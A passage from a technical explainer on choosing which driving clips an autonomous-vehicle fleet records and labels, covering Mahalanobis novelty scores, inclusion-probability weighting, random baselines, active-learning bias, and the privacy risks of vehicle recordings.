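The first runs along the line and has a variance of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The second measures the mismatch between legs and torso and has a variance of only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Because a and b are uncorrelated, each squared deviation can simply be divided by its own variance:

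d² = a² ÷ 1.9 + b² ÷ 0.1.

The result, d, is the Mahalanobis distance. If past pedestrians follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the share of them that have a larger distance is e^(−d²/2).

| Pedestrian | Plain distance | d² | Mahalanobis distance | Share of past pedestrians farther out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the car (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 12% |
| Carrying a box (1, −1) | 1.4 | 20 | 4.5 | 0.005% |

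The same calculation for any number of features is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the new feature vector, μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, divides the deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction.

Real feature vectors have thousands of entries, which makes Σ hard to estimate. With 2,560 features, Σ has almost 3.3 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse if there are fewer examples than features. A common remedy is shrinkage, which blends the measured covariance with a matrix that treats all features as uncorrelated and equally variable. This makes the calculation stable but lowers the scores of unusual combinations. In the example, giving the simpler matrix a 20% weight would cut the box carrier's d² from 20 to 7.1.

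### Density, reconstruction and uncertainty

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that past data form a single cloud. Other density scores avoid this assumption, for example by fitting several clouds, as Zhao and colleagues did for take-offs, or by measuring the distance to the nearest stored examples. Measuring that distance takes more memory and computing time as more examples are stored.

A reconstruction score measures the error a network makes when it compresses an image and rebuilds it. The network is trained only on past data, so a large error suggests unfamiliar content. In their 2025 paper on a novelty score for in-vehicle recording, Reis and colleagues note that such methods struggle when the data shift and often need costly retraining. The score might also miss an unusual sight, such as a person carrying a plain, pale mattress, because the mattress might be easy to rebuild.

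Uncertainty scores estimate how uncertain a model's output is, for example by comparing the outputs of several versions of the model. They suit borderline cases but can miss errors where the detector is wrong with high confidence, such as when it fails to detect a person at the kerb.

### A score that adapts as it records

Reis and colleagues built a Mahalanobis score that updates its summary of what is normal as the vehicle drives. Their software crops each object of interest, resizes the crop to 64 by 64 pixels and extracts 2,560 features with part of EfficientNet-B4, an existing image network. If d² exceeds a threshold, the recorder saves the image and adds the crop to the summary. Otherwise, it discards the image and leaves the summary unchanged.

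The update doesn't require the old feature vectors. If the summary covers N crops and K new ones arrive, then

new mean = (N × old mean + K × mean of the new crops) ÷ (N + K).

To compute the covariance, the software keeps two running totals: the sum of all feature vectors and the sum of each vector multiplied by its own transpose. Processing time per frame therefore stays constant however much the vehicle has recorded.

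Reis and colleagues report a speed of 32 frames a second in the worst case, with 64 novel objects in one image. Their separate timings for scoring and updating add up to 32.7 milliseconds, or just under 31 frames a second, on a desktop processor and graphics card. That speed would be enough for one of the example fleet's 11 cameras. Larger crops take much longer to process because the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of features. Updating the matrix took about 79 milliseconds for crops of 128 by 128 pixels and almost 9 seconds for crops of 256 by 256.

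They tested the score on a German collection of traffic sign images, with 8,164 for training and 12,629 for testing. To simulate repetitive driving, they duplicated the training images up to 16 times and fed them to the filter in random order. They then trained a sign classifier on each filtered dataset, on a random sample of the same size and on the full data, using five random starting points for each.

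Without duplication, dropping 10% of the images raised test accuracy from 42% to 44%, or about 250 more correct answers. With eight copies of every image, accuracy held or improved even after the filter discarded over 90% of the data. Random samples sometimes did as well, but their results varied more and were worse on average. Very strict filtering made the classifier collapse. In the fourfold-duplicated data, the most balanced selection left out 99.5% of the images and kept only about 170.

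The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a tenth of a dataset with eight copies of each image is still 80% of the original number of images. Reis and colleagues found that size to be the best at every level of duplication. Copying also puts random sampling at a disadvantage. A random tenth of the eightfold data would hold 6,530 images, only about 4,650 of them different, while a filter that rejects exact copies can fill the same space with different images. Real traffic produces near-copies, such as the same parked van from slightly different angles, which are harder to recognise as redundant.

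The classifier was also very small, with two convolutional layers of 12 and 18 channels followed by two small fully connected layers. A larger model might have made better use of the images that the filter dropped, so a gain of two percentage points at such low accuracy is weak evidence of a similar gain in a production detector.

The method's biggest limitation for a recorder is that it scores cropped images. The test images already showed one sign each, but in a car a detector has to find the object first. The software can score the person with the mattress if the detector mistakes them for a sign, but not during the two seconds of the original scene in which the detector outputs nothing. Scoring whole images would avoid this problem, and Reis and colleagues plan to extend the method to whole scenes.

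A single cloud also adapts in an undesirable way. Suppose the pedestrian summary covers 1,000 people and the recorder adds 100 box carriers at (1, −1). Their d² drops from 20 to 6.5, as it should. But the new examples widen the cloud in both directions, so d² also drops from 20 to 9.3 for someone at (−1, 1), whose torso is visible above a low wall that hides the legs. The recorder has never saved an example of such a person. Reis and colleagues are investigating mixtures of several clouds, which could reduce this effect.

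### A larger test on driving images

Evidence from real roads is more modest. In the Chalmers University of Technology master's thesis *Novelty-Aware Frame Selection for Streaming Object Detection*, Lindberg (2026) applied a Mahalanobis score to about 88,000 images from European roads. He first trained a detector on 2,000 daytime city images and used their features as the reference. The remaining images then arrived one at a time, and the detector trained only on those the score selected.

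Lindberg set the threshold so that 20% of the reference images would exceed it. With a fixed reference, however, the filter accepted 77% of the later images, including nearly all of those taken at night. Much of this stream did differ from daytime city driving, but overfitting may explain part of the excess. The 2,048 features he used are too many for 2,000 images to give a good estimate of their covariance, and the summary can then fit its own images so closely that any new image looks distant. The acceptance rate passed 80% while the stream still consisted of cloudy daytime city scenes, which supports this explanation. A developer can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on images not used to calculate the summary.

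Periodically recalculating the features, reference and threshold reduced acceptance to between 21% and 27% in the main variants. When Lindberg left the original 2,000 images out of the reference, it shifted toward the images the filter had recently accepted, and the detector ended up slightly worse than with random selection.

With the original images included, novelty selection raised mean average precision by at most 0.0067 over random selection of the same number of images, on scores of about 0.24. The smallest of the four gains was within the noise. Lindberg points out that a dark, nearly empty road can have a high novelty score but be of little use for training the detector, while a familiar street full of people may be more useful. A clip of the dark road may still be worth saving if the recorder is meant to discover new conditions, but a developer can't assume that the most novel clips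 are the best training data.

### Recording what the dataset still lacks

In the Fast Data proposal, Reis and colleagues judge an input by how much it would improve the dataset rather than by whether it is unusual. They point out that many anomaly detectors define normal from training data and keep that definition fixed while the vehicle drives. Such a detector would keep flagging the canopied scooters as new long after the developers had enough clips of them.

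The proposal describes recording as a feedback loop. At step k, the vehicle receives an input x[k] and calculates its features, z[k]. The state θ[k] is a compact estimate of what the dataset contains, and the target θ* describes what it should contain, for instance in terms of balance or diversity. The value of the input depends on both:

ψ[k] = V(θ[k−1], θ*, z[k]).

In words, V estimates how far this input would close the gap between the current dataset and the desired one. The decision is

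u[k] = F(ψ[k]), where u[k] is 1 to keep the input and 0 to discard it.

The dataset D then grows only if the vehicle keeps the input, and the state is updated for the next decision:

D[k] = D[k−1] ∪ {x[k] if u[k] = 1}

θ[k] = E(θ[k−1], z[k]).

Suppose the target is equal numbers of clips from day, dusk and night, and the dataset is 70% day, 10% dusk and 20% night. A dusk clip is the most valuable and a day clip has no value. This rule would favour the mattress clip, but only because of the lighting. It would value the mattress itself only if the state and target included features that distinguish it from other objects.

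In the last equation, the state changes with every input, whether or not the vehicle keeps it, although the paper's own requirements include updating the state based on the decision. As written, θ describes what the vehicle has encountered rather than what the dataset contains. A scooter that passes the car hundreds of times could then count as well covered even if no clip of it was saved. Updating the state only when u[k] = 1 would fix this, and the 2025 novelty score already worked that way.

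The proposal contains no experiment. Reis and colleagues leave it to future work to implement the components and validate them in real driving. As an example of an implementation, they cite an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. There, Reis, Rigoll and colleagues (2025), in *A Feedback-Control Framework for Efficient Dataset Collection from In-Vehicle Data Streams*, keep each input with a probability that depends on its Mahalanobis distance. After a warm-up period, their first rule is

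probability of keeping = 1 − e^(−d²/2).

The rule separates ordinary from extraordinary inputs poorly. It never keeps an input at the mean and almost always keeps a distant one, but it would keep the ordinary nearby pedestrian 88% of the time and the box carrier almost every time. In a simulated stream of 6,000 points, it kept 3,353. Adding features worsens the problem, because the average d² of ordinary data equals the number of features. With 20 features, a typical input would have a more than 99.9% chance of being kept.

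Their second rule is meant to cover a chosen region evenly. The probability of keeping a point rises with distance within the region but drops to zero beyond its edge. The rule kept 877 of the 6,000 points and spread them almost evenly. The cutoff is a serious flaw for finding novel conditions, because the rule always discards the most unusual inputs.

Reis and colleagues used the method to balance the number of vehicles per image in real data from the research car CoCar NextGen. They report that the resulting dataset was 25.9% more balanced and took up 39.8% less storage. This shows that feedback can balance a property that developers have chosen and can measure, which is much easier than looking for unknown conditions.

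A fleet also needs a shared state, because if each of the example fleet's 1,000 vehicles kept its own, all of them might record the same new scooter. Lindberg simulated four vehicles and a server that combined accepted images from each vehicle into a common reference after every round of training. At first, the vehicle assigned to bad weather and darkness in the city accepted over half of its images, while the one with familiar daytime scenes accepted under 20%. By about the tenth round, all four had settled at roughly 10 to 20%.

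### When the score reflects the camera

*Asleep at the Wheel* (Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque, August 2026) shows how easily a test can make a novelty score look better than it is. The researchers used V-JEPA 2, a video network from Meta that turns a clip into 1,024 features. They left this network unchanged and trained a small second network, the predictor, on unlabelled clips from the nuScenes driving dataset. The predictor received the features of a video with half of each frame blanked out and predicted the features of the complete video. The novelty score was the predictor's error, on the theory that unfamiliar content is harder to predict.

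They used average precision to measure how well the score ranked clips that a person would want to review, such as those with reckless driving or unexpected manoeuvres. Average precision is calculated by finding the share of worthwhile clips among all clips up to each position that holds a worthwhile one, then averaging these shares. If the worthwhile clips are in positions 1, 2 and 10, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.77. A random ranking scores about the share of worthwhile clips in the whole set.

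| Test | Worthwhile clips | Routine clips | Chance level | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across datasets | 32: 13 from Waymo, 9 from BDD100K, 10 from nuScenes | 32 from nuScenes | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Within nuScenes | 20 | 63 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The same trained predictor produced both results. In the first test, 22 of the 32 worthwhile clips came from other datasets, whose cameras, resolution and colour processing differ from those of nuScenes. The average novelty score was 0.103 for clips from the other datasets and 0.027 for nuScenes clips. When used only to tell the datasets apart, the score had an area under the curve of 0.965, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

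By a rough calculation, a score that ranked all 22 outside clips first and ordered the nuScenes clips at random would have an average precision of about 0.9, even though it carried no information about what happens in a clip.

Pavuluri and colleagues suggest that training caused the problem. The predictor can reduce its average error most reliably by learning what nearly all nuScenes clips have in common, including the look of the camera images. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van affects only a few clips and a small part of each frame, so learning about such events barely reduces the average error. Without a trained predictor, the change in features caused by blanking out part of the video hardly separated the datasets (area under the curve 0.45).

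A simple classifier trained on the features of 437 labelled clips reached an average precision of 0.50 on the nuScenes test, so the features did contain useful information. The trained predictor scored 0.29, and novelty scores that needed no training did about as well. For example, the distance to the nearest other clips scored 0.30, as did a predictor with random weights.

Pavuluri and colleagues limit their claim to one unchanged video network, one predictor and one way of blanking out frames. The nuScenes test had only 20 clips worth reviewing, as judged by two annotators. Averaging the features over a whole clip may also have hidden brief or small events. On the larger set of 437 clips, the novelty score reached 0.32 against a chance level of 0.21, so it may carry a weak signal. A clip can also be worth reviewing without being novel. For example, a driver may run a red light in a scene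 that looks familiar.

The same confusion could arise in a fleet. If a workshop fits a replacement camera with slightly warmer colours, every street that car drives down may get a high novelty score. The car could then use up its 48 triggered clips on ordinary traffic and fail to record something that is actually new, such as a mattress in the road.

### Testing a score before fielding it

To prevent this kind of error, Pavuluri and colleagues recommend drawing both worthwhile and routine clips from every source. In the mattress example, an engineer could use the fleet's own cars to film a colleague carrying a mattress along several streets, then film the colleague walking the same streets empty-handed at the same time of day. If the score rises only with the mattress, the camera and the location can't be the reason.

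She should also check whether the score predicts which car, camera version or city a routine clip came from. A strong link to the city may reflect real differences between streets, but a strong link to the camera version is a warning that the score may be measuring differences between cameras. If the score performs poorly, training a probe on the same features helps to explain why. If the probe finds mattresses and the novelty score doesn't, the features are adequate, and a small classifier like the one in Tesla's patent would be a better trigger for this condition. If neither finds them, she may need different features or more labelled examples for the probe.

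The score also has to work at the alarm rate the upload allowance permits. A good ranking of 83 clips doesn't show how well the score works when a vehicle can keep only about one second in 3,700. The engineer needs roughly 100 hours of ordinary driving (an illustrative figure) to observe 100 false alarms at that rate. She should compare the clips the score selects with the same number chosen at random, as Lindberg did.

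Staged scenes test only conditions someone has already imagined. To get closer to an unknown condition, an engineer can remove all examples of a familiar object, such as scooters, from the reference data and check whether scooters receive high novelty scores in recordings from the same cameras. The network that computes the features must not have been trained on scooters either, or the test will be too easy. Repeating the test with wheelchairs, horses and prams would show how much the result depends on the object, though the next unknown condition may resemble none of them.

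## Recording at random to correct for selective triggers

A trigger that works well fills the recordings with unusual driving. Suppose that 20% of the example fleet's triggered clips in one month show low sun on a wet road, because glare makes detections flicker and drivers brake. An engineer with only these clips might think that the fleet spends a fifth of its time in such conditions. To correct this selection bias, she needs each window's inclusion probability, the chance that that stretch of driving is recorded. All figures for the fleet in this section are illustrative.

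The fleet's driving for the month contains 9 million 20-second windows. The vehicles record 2,000 of them at random, so each random clip represents 4,500 windows. If low sun on a wet road appears in 6 random clips, she estimates that it occurred in 27,000 windows, or 0.3% of driving. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.1% to 0.65%, because six is a small count, but even its upper end is far below 20%.

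The random clips also show how much the triggers over-represent these scenes. The triggers captured 9,600 of the estimated 27,000 windows with low sun, or about 36%, but only 0.4% of all other windows.

Selective triggers also bias measurements of the detector's error rate. Suppose the detector makes an error in 30% of triggered clips and 1% of random ones. After a software update, the error rate in triggered clips drops to 25%. The detector may have improved, or it may only flicker less, so that the flicker trigger saves different scenes. The choice of random clips doesn't depend on the detector's output, so they allow a fairer comparison.

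Random clips can measure common conditions but are poor at finding rare ones. The fleet encounters a person hidden by a carried object 50 times a month, so the expected number of random clips showing one is 50 ÷ 4,500, or about 0.01 a month. At that rate, the fleet would record one every seven and a half years. Triggers with 80% recall would record 40 a month.

### Weighting clips by their inclusion probability

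An engineer can combine both kinds of clip if she knows each one's inclusion probability. Let yᵢ be 1 if window i shows the condition and 0 otherwise, and let πᵢ be the window's inclusion probability. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952:

estimated total = sum of yᵢ ÷ πᵢ over all recorded windows.

To see why it works, let Iᵢ be 1 if the vehicle records window i and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is then the sum of Iᵢyᵢ ÷ πᵢ over all 9 million windows. If the month could be repeated many times, the average of Iᵢ would be πᵢ, which cancels the πᵢ in the denominator. The average estimate would therefore be the sum of yᵢ, which is the true total. If πᵢ is zero for some windows, the vehicle never records them, and the estimate leaves out every occurrence in them. The same formula works for other quantities, such as the number of pedestrians the detector missed.

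If the vehicles upload every triggered clip, a window that fires a trigger has an inclusion probability of 1, and any other window has a probability of 1 in 4,500. Suppose that two of the six random clips with low sun also fired a trigger. The combined estimate is 9,600 + 4 × 4,500 = 27,600 windows, with a standard error of about 9,000, compared with 11,000 for the random clips alone. This calculation works only if the vehicles keep running their triggers during random clips and store the results.

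For the hidden pedestrian, the weights are too unequal to be useful. Each of the 40 triggered clips counts once. Each of the 10 occurrences that the triggers miss has a 1 in 4,500 chance of being recorded at random, and counts 4,500 times if it is. The estimate is 40 in nearly every month, but about once in 37 years a random clip captures a missed occurrence and the estimate jumps to 4,540. The long-run average is the correct 50, but a monthly estimate of 40 is near that only because the triggers happen to catch most occurrences.

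Capping the weights prevents such jumps but brings back some bias. With a cap of 100, the exceptional month's estimate would be 140, but the long-run average would fall to 40.2. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-moderation system and caps extreme weights when estimating how many bad items the system lets through. It also reports unweighted results as a check.

### Giving every window a chance

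With the yes-or-no triggers that Reis and colleagues describe, a window's inclusion probability is 1 or 0 unless the vehicle also records random clips. A partly random trigger gives every window some chance of being recorded, and that chance rises with the window's score. One simple version divides windows into bands, or strata, by score and records a fixed share of each band. The table applies this method to the fleet's 50,000 clips.

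| Score | Windows | Chance of recording | Clips | Clips with low sun on a wet road | Estimated windows with low sun on a wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60,000 | 1 in 2 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Medium | 840,000 | 1 in 60 | 14,000 | 150 | 9,000 |
| Low | 8,100,000 | 1 in 1,350 | 6,000 | 4 | 5,400 |
| Total | 9,000,000 | | 50,000 | 6,154 | 26,400 |

The standard error falls to about 2,800 windows. The four low-score clips contribute a fifth of the estimate but 93% of its variance, because each one represents 1,350 windows.

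A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights.

It gives the number of equally weighted random clips that would measure a property unrelated to the score about as precisely. This number is about 7,400 for the stratified design but only about 2,000 for the original design of 48,000 triggered and 2,000 random clips, so the triggered clips add almost nothing to such a measurement. However, the stratified design records only half the high-score windows, so the number of hidden pedestrians it finds each month falls from 40 to about 20.

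The two novelty-based rules by Reis and colleagues are also partly random, but both give some inputs no chance of being kept. Setting a minimum probability, such as 1 in 4,500, would fix this.

How a vehicle uses its allowance also affects the probabilities. Recording two random clips per vehicle gives every window the same chance of being recorded only if all vehicles drive for the same amount of time. Driving time can be very uneven. Wang and colleagues report that in the BATON driving data, the top 5 of 150 drivers contributed 31.3% of the hours, while the median driver contributed about 25 minutes. If a taxi drives 200 hours a month, a private car drives 10, and each records two random clips, the taxi's clips would each have a weight of 18,000 and the private car's a weight of 900. It is better for each vehicle to draw a random number for every window and record the window with a probability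 of 1 in 4,500. The taxi would then record about eight clips a month, and the private car one every two or three months.

If a vehicle uploads only the clips triggered by its first 48 alarms in a month, later alarms have no chance of being included. Instead, it can store the first 48 clips and then, at the k-th alarm, replace a randomly chosen stored clip with the new one with probability 48 ÷ k. At the end of the month, every alarm has had the same chance of having its clip kept.

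The vehicle should store the inclusion probability with each clip, because estimating it later is much less reliable. Netflix does the same when it tests which artwork to show viewers, according to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026). In a benchmark on allocating limited resources, *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that the error of simple weighting grew 1.9 to 4.9 times when the probabilities were estimated.

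### Baselines in the SHRP 2 driving study

Traffic researchers have long combined triggered and random recordings. SHRP 2, the American study whose crashes the European Commission used to test its indicators, recorded about 3,400 drivers from 2010 to 2013. The data cover approximately 35 million vehicle miles and more than a million hours of video, according to the Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?*

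*Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) explains how the team found crashes and near-crashes. The cars recorded whole trips, and the team ran most of the triggers on the recordings afterwards. One trigger flagged deceleration of at least 0.65 g (6.4 metres per second squared), and another used a limit of 0.3 g on freeways. Others flagged swerves, sudden acceleration or the activation of safety systems. Drivers could also press a button to report an incident.

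Reviewers checked the most severe signals first and used video to decide what had happened. They confirmed a crash, a near-crash or a less urgent conflict in 22% of cases from the 0.65 g trigger, 8% from the freeway trigger and under 1% from the swerve trigger. In total, they identified 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes.

The team also drew random samples of ordinary driving, called baselines. Hankey and colleagues explain why with the example of mirror checks, which drivers make so often that they will precede many crashes even if they don't cause any. Only a comparison with ordinary driving can show whether a behaviour is more common before crashes. If drivers are using a phone in 6% of crashes and 2% of baselines, the crash risk during phone use is about three times the risk at other times. If mirror checks appear in 20% of both, they aren't associated with a higher risk.

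The main sample has 20,000 baselines, stratified by driver in proportion to the time each person drove above 5 mph, with at least one per driver. Researchers can use them to estimate how common a behaviour or road condition is, or to compare ordinary driving with crashes. Another 12,586 baselines are available for studies that need more data and can accept a less balanced sample. They exist because the team started sampling before it had all the data and later rebalanced the sample.

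The team considered matching each crash with baselines from similar conditions, such as weather and time of day. Matching can reduce bias in a narrow comparison, but matched baselines can't show how common a condition is. An engineer studying whether low sun causes missed pedestrian detections could likewise compare clips from the same streets with and without glare. She would still need random clips to find out how often the fleet encounters glare.

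Baselines don't correct for crashes and near-crashes that the triggers missed. Hankey and colleagues expect that many more near-crashes remain undetected, including some in which another vehicle almost hit the participant's car from the side. If distracted drivers often fail to brake or swerve, the triggers will miss more of their near-crashes, and a comparison with baselines will understate the risk of distraction. SHRP 2, like an airline, can at least run new triggers on its stored trips, but the example fleet has to draw its random clips while the vehicles are driving.

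### Correcting fleet logs afterwards

Selection can greatly change the mix of driving in a fleet dataset. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes a model that generates driving video. The model's developers started with a pool of fleet clips, 82.8% of which showed straight roads. They kept every clip with a rare tag and removed many of the common ones, leaving 26.7% of the pool. This raised the share of rain from 3.7% to 13.9% and that of unprotected left turns from 4.6% to 17.1%.

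Because the developers kept all the rare clips, this change is easy to reverse: 13.9% × 0.267 = 3.7%. The result is the share of rain in the pool, which equals the share of rain in the fleet's driving only if the pool is representative. Similarly, rain, fog and snow make up about 6.3% of the rebalanced training data in *ZYT-World* (2026), but this figure doesn't measure the weather on the fleet's routes.

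If nobody stored the inclusion probabilities, engineers can try to estimate weights by comparing two datasets. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, did this for road tests whose mix of traffic changed from week to week. They converted each scenario into a feature vector and trained a classifier to tell the two periods apart. Where the periods differed noticeably, they weighted the earlier scenarios by

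share of scenarios in the later period ÷ share in the earlier period,

with an upper limit on the weight. For example, if U-turns rose from 2% to 3% of scenarios, each earlier U-turn would count 1.5 times.

The researchers used these weights to predict how often passengers would experience uncomfortable driving in two later periods. The predictions differed from the measured rates by only 0.96% and 0.50%. However, the shifts between weeks were small. The classifier was correct about 53% of the time, close to chance, compared with 66.5% for data from different regions.

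The method also assumes that the earlier data contain every kind of scenario in the later data, and that the features capture whatever affects the result. Triggered clips can easily violate the first assumption. If no trigger fires for a person standing still at the kerb, there are no clips of that scene to weight. Weighting also adds variance, and Lu and colleagues show that it helps only when it removes enough bias to compensate.

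### Choosing which clips to label

Engineers select again when they choose which clips to label. The fleet uploads 50,000 clips a month, but annotators can label only 1,200. In active learning, engineers use a model to help choose the examples that would be most informative, often those for which its predictions are least certain. The model's average error is then likely to be higher on these examples than on the whole set.

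Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that remove this bias. Simple inverse weighting doesn't work here because nobody labels the same clip twice, so each choice changes the chances for the next. Suppose an engineer chooses M clips from a pool of N, one at a time, and the m-th clip had probability q of being chosen at that step. Its weight is

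v = 1 + (N − M) ÷ (N − m) × [1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1].

She multiplies each clip's error by its weight and averages the results. If every remaining clip is equally likely to be chosen at each step, all weights are 1, so the result is an ordinary average.

As with recording, every clip needs a nonzero chance of being picked. If the engineer always picks the highest-scoring clip, the estimate omits the errors of clips she could never have picked. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random some of the time. With N = 50,000, M = 1,200 and a random pick 10% of the time, the first clip has a weight of about 9.8 if it isn't the top-scoring one, and 0.02 if it is. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the roughly 120 randomly picked clips. The weights are less extreme if the probability of picking a clip rises gradually with its score.

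These weights correct only for how clips were chosen for labeling. To estimate the detector's performance across all driving, the engineer must also divide each clip's error by the probability that the clip was recorded.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the ideal probability of sampling an example is proportional to the model's error on it, which would make the estimate exact for the pool. Nobody knows the errors in advance, but predicting them well helps. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) grouped unlabelled images by the model's predicted performance and sampled from each group. Its estimates were up to ten times as efficient as those from simple random samples.

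Removing the bias from a model's training data doesn't always improve the model. When Farquhar and colleagues trained a linear regression on actively chosen points, weighting the points to remove the bias improved its predictions. A straight line can't fit every point, so too many unusual points pull it away from the rest. But weighting made a neural network with about 80,000 parameters slightly less accurate at recognising handwritten digits.

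Farquhar and colleagues' explanation is that two biases partly cancelled out. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error underestimates its error on new data. Active learning selects difficult examples, which raises the training error. Removing only the second bias leaves nothing to offset the first. The experiments used small images and a small network, so a large driving model may behave differently. They recommend the weights more firmly for evaluating a finished model, because the weights take little computation and usually help.

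Training on examples selected for difficulty can also produce a worse model than training on randomly selected ones. In one comparison in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a model scored 72.0 on a combined measure of driving quality before training on additional data. Adding randomly chosen data raised the score to 72.8, while adding the data the model was most uncertain about lowered it to 70.8. The best selection method raised it to 77.4.

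## Protecting the privacy of people in the recordings

Annotators will see people who never agreed to appear in the clips, whichever clips the engineers choose to label. If an average clip shows ten people outside the car, the example fleet's 50,000 clips a month contain 500,000 appearances by passers-by. (The fleet figures in this section are illustrative.) The clips also contain information about the car's driver and owner.

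### Who a clip can identify

The table follows a clip from the camera to the archive.

| Stage | What the data contain | Whom someone could identify |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and ring buffer | Full images, plus sound and cabin video if the car records them | Passers-by by face, other drivers by number plate, the car's own driver by voice or appearance |
| Saved clip | The same, plus time, position and driver inputs | The owner too, if the clip starts in their driveway |
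| Upload | The clip and a vehicle or account number | The owner, by looking up the number |
| Labelling | Images on an annotator's screen | Anyone the annotator happens to know |
| Archive | Months of clips from the same car | The owner and regular passengers, by the places the car keeps returning to |

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, considers most vehicle data to be personal data. Its *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021) note that camera data may include passers-by. Journey details, driving style and even wear on parts can also identify someone when a company combines them with other files, especially through the vehicle identification number.

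Blurring faces doesn't remove these links. Suppose the archive blurs the person's face in the mattress clip but keeps the exact position and the time, 18:42 on 1 September. A neighbour who knows that a new tenant moved into number 14 that evening can work out who was carrying the mattress.

The car's owner is even easier to identify, because her clips together show where she goes. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined fifteen months of phone location records for 1.5 million people. Each record gave only the hour and the nearest antenna, yet four records were enough to single out 95% of the people. A car in the example fleet uploads 50 exact times and places a month. Replacing the owner's name with a number therefore offers little protection if all her clips carry the same number.

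Giving every clip its own random number is safer, and engineers can still weight the clips because each one carries its inclusion probability. Calibration data are a less obvious problem. Camera angles differ slightly from car to car, so precise values could link clips from the same car as reliably as a serial number. The developer should store these values separately and restrict access to them.

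### Shared videos, exposed locations and sold driving data

Between 2019 and 2022, groups of Tesla employees shared customers' videos and images over an internal messaging system, nine former employees told Reuters (The National, *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars*, 2023). Some recordings showed crashes and road-rage incidents. "We could see inside people's garages and their private properties," one former employee told Reuters (Fortune, 2023). Blurring faces would not have hidden the garages. Tesla's privacy notice described camera recordings as anonymous, but several employees said that a company program could show where a video came from (IAPP, *Former Tesla employees allegedly circulated videos of customers captured by their vehicle*, 2023).

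Even without images, a log of a car's positions can show where someone sleeps, works and sees a doctor. In December 2024, the German magazine Der Spiegel revealed that Volkswagen's software subsidiary Cariad had left the movement data of 800,000 electric cars and their owners' contact details accessible online for months. CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* (2024) puts the number of cars with precise locations at 460,000. Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks* attributes the leak to a misconfiguration in two applications and reports that the positions were accurate to 10 centimetres. Outsiders could have tracked more than 30 Hamburg police cars. According to TechRadar's *Over 800,000 electric car owners and drivers may have had private info*, one mayor found that her car had logged its position every time she switched it off.

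A recorder without cameras could still lead to a privacy case like the one against General Motors. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company and its subsidiary OnStar of collecting and selling precise location and driving behaviour data from millions of vehicles without adequate notice or consent. The FTC pointed out that such data can be used to set insurance rates. It finalised a settlement in January 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026). General Motors may not disclose these data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. The FTC explains that, for 20 years, the company must also obtain express consent before it collects, uses or shares connected vehicle data, with some exceptions, and let US consumers request copies of their data and its deletion.

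### Recording and keeping less

The ring buffer already protects privacy to some extent, because each vehicle in the example fleet overwrites over 99% of what its sensors measure. A developer can filter the data further on board, for example by leaving out cabin video and sound when the search concerns pedestrians. In its 2023 position paper on filming during development drives (*Positionspapier zur audiovisuellen Umgebungserfassung im Rahmen von Entwicklungsfahrten*), the conference of Germany's data protection authorities (DSK) suggests deleting irrelevant data automatically during or right after recording.

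The DSK also expects developers to justify in advance why they can't avoid filming places such as playgrounds, schools, hospitals and places of worship. The simplest filter switches the recorder off near these places, which sets the inclusion probability there to zero. Estimates from the random clips would then no longer cover children outside schools, whom a pedestrian detector particularly needs to recognise. The DSK accepts that protecting vulnerable people in traffic could, in exceptional cases, justify the filming.

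Cutting the start and end of every trip hides the owner's home but also loses data. If trips average 30 minutes and the car never records the first and last two, the fleet loses 13% of its driving data, much of it from residential streets, where cars can meet unusual sights such as people carrying mattresses. Keeping those clips but replacing the exact position with a district and a road type loses less. However, a shop sign in the image can still reveal the street, and coarser data protect people less than one might expect. De Montjoye and colleagues found that the share of location traces that were unique declined with roughly the tenth root of resolution, so making the data ten times as coarse would reduce that share by only about a fifth.

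Deleting clips sooner limits how much a leak can expose. If the fleet keeps clips for two years, the archive holds 1.2 million of them, compared with 150,000 if it deletes them after three months. But early deletion also limits what engineers can investigate later. If they first hear of the canopied scooters in the fifth month, the clips showing when the scooters appeared may be gone. A reasonable compromise is to delete unlabelled clips early and keep the few that have proved useful.

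Limiting who can view the recordings addresses what happened at Tesla. The German Aerospace Center stores raw recordings, automatically anonymised images and manually checked images separately, according to its *Test vehicles with cameras*. It acknowledges that automatic processing may miss something. A developer can give most engineers access only to the anonymised images, log every viewing of the originals, and have a gatekeeper like the airlines' approve exceptions. This slows engineers down whenever they need an original.

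### Blurring, and the people it misses

In *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation*, Buettner, Azer and Flohr (2026) tested a method that uses existing general-purpose models. A segmentation model finds people and vehicles from text prompts, then searches enlarged crops of the vehicles for number plates and occupants. A second model estimates each person's 3D body shape to determine whether the face is turned towards the camera. The software blurs the visible heads and fills the plates with white.

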